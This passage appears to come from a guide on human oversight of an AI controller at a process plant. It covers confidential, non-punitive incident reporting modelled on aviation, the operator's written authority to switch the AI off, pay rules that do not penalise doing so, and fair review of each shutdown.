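People report their own mistakes only if doing so is safe. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. The FAA generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, although this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. EU law also protects people who report aviation incidents, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

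A plant can adopt similar rules. Someone outside the operator's line of management receives the report, removes the name and tells the crews what changed as a result. The plant also promises not to use override logs or planted cases for discipline. An operator who expects punishment for approving a bad request has a good reason not to say why it looked convincing, which is the information trainers most need.

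#### Authority to switch the AI off

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers of high-risk AI to have authority, and every plant should put that authority in writing whether or not the Act applies. The column's operator may switch the AI off at any time without asking the supervisor, and need not give a reason until the column is steady. The supervisor can send help but cannot order the operator to switch the AI back on while the operator still doubts it.

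Pay and targets must not penalise crews for switching the AI off. If a crew's bonus depends on steam savings, its members lose money each time they do so. The plant can prevent this by excluding periods with the AI off from the bonus calculation.

Someone should still review each use of the switch, because an unnecessary use may reveal a confusing display or a gap in training. The reviewer should judge the decision only by what the operator could have known at the time. If the bottom temperature reading was falling while the AI called for less steam, switching it off was reasonable, even if the thermometer later turned out to be faulty. If nobody has switched the AI off for a year, the supervisor should ask the operators whether they feel free to do so.
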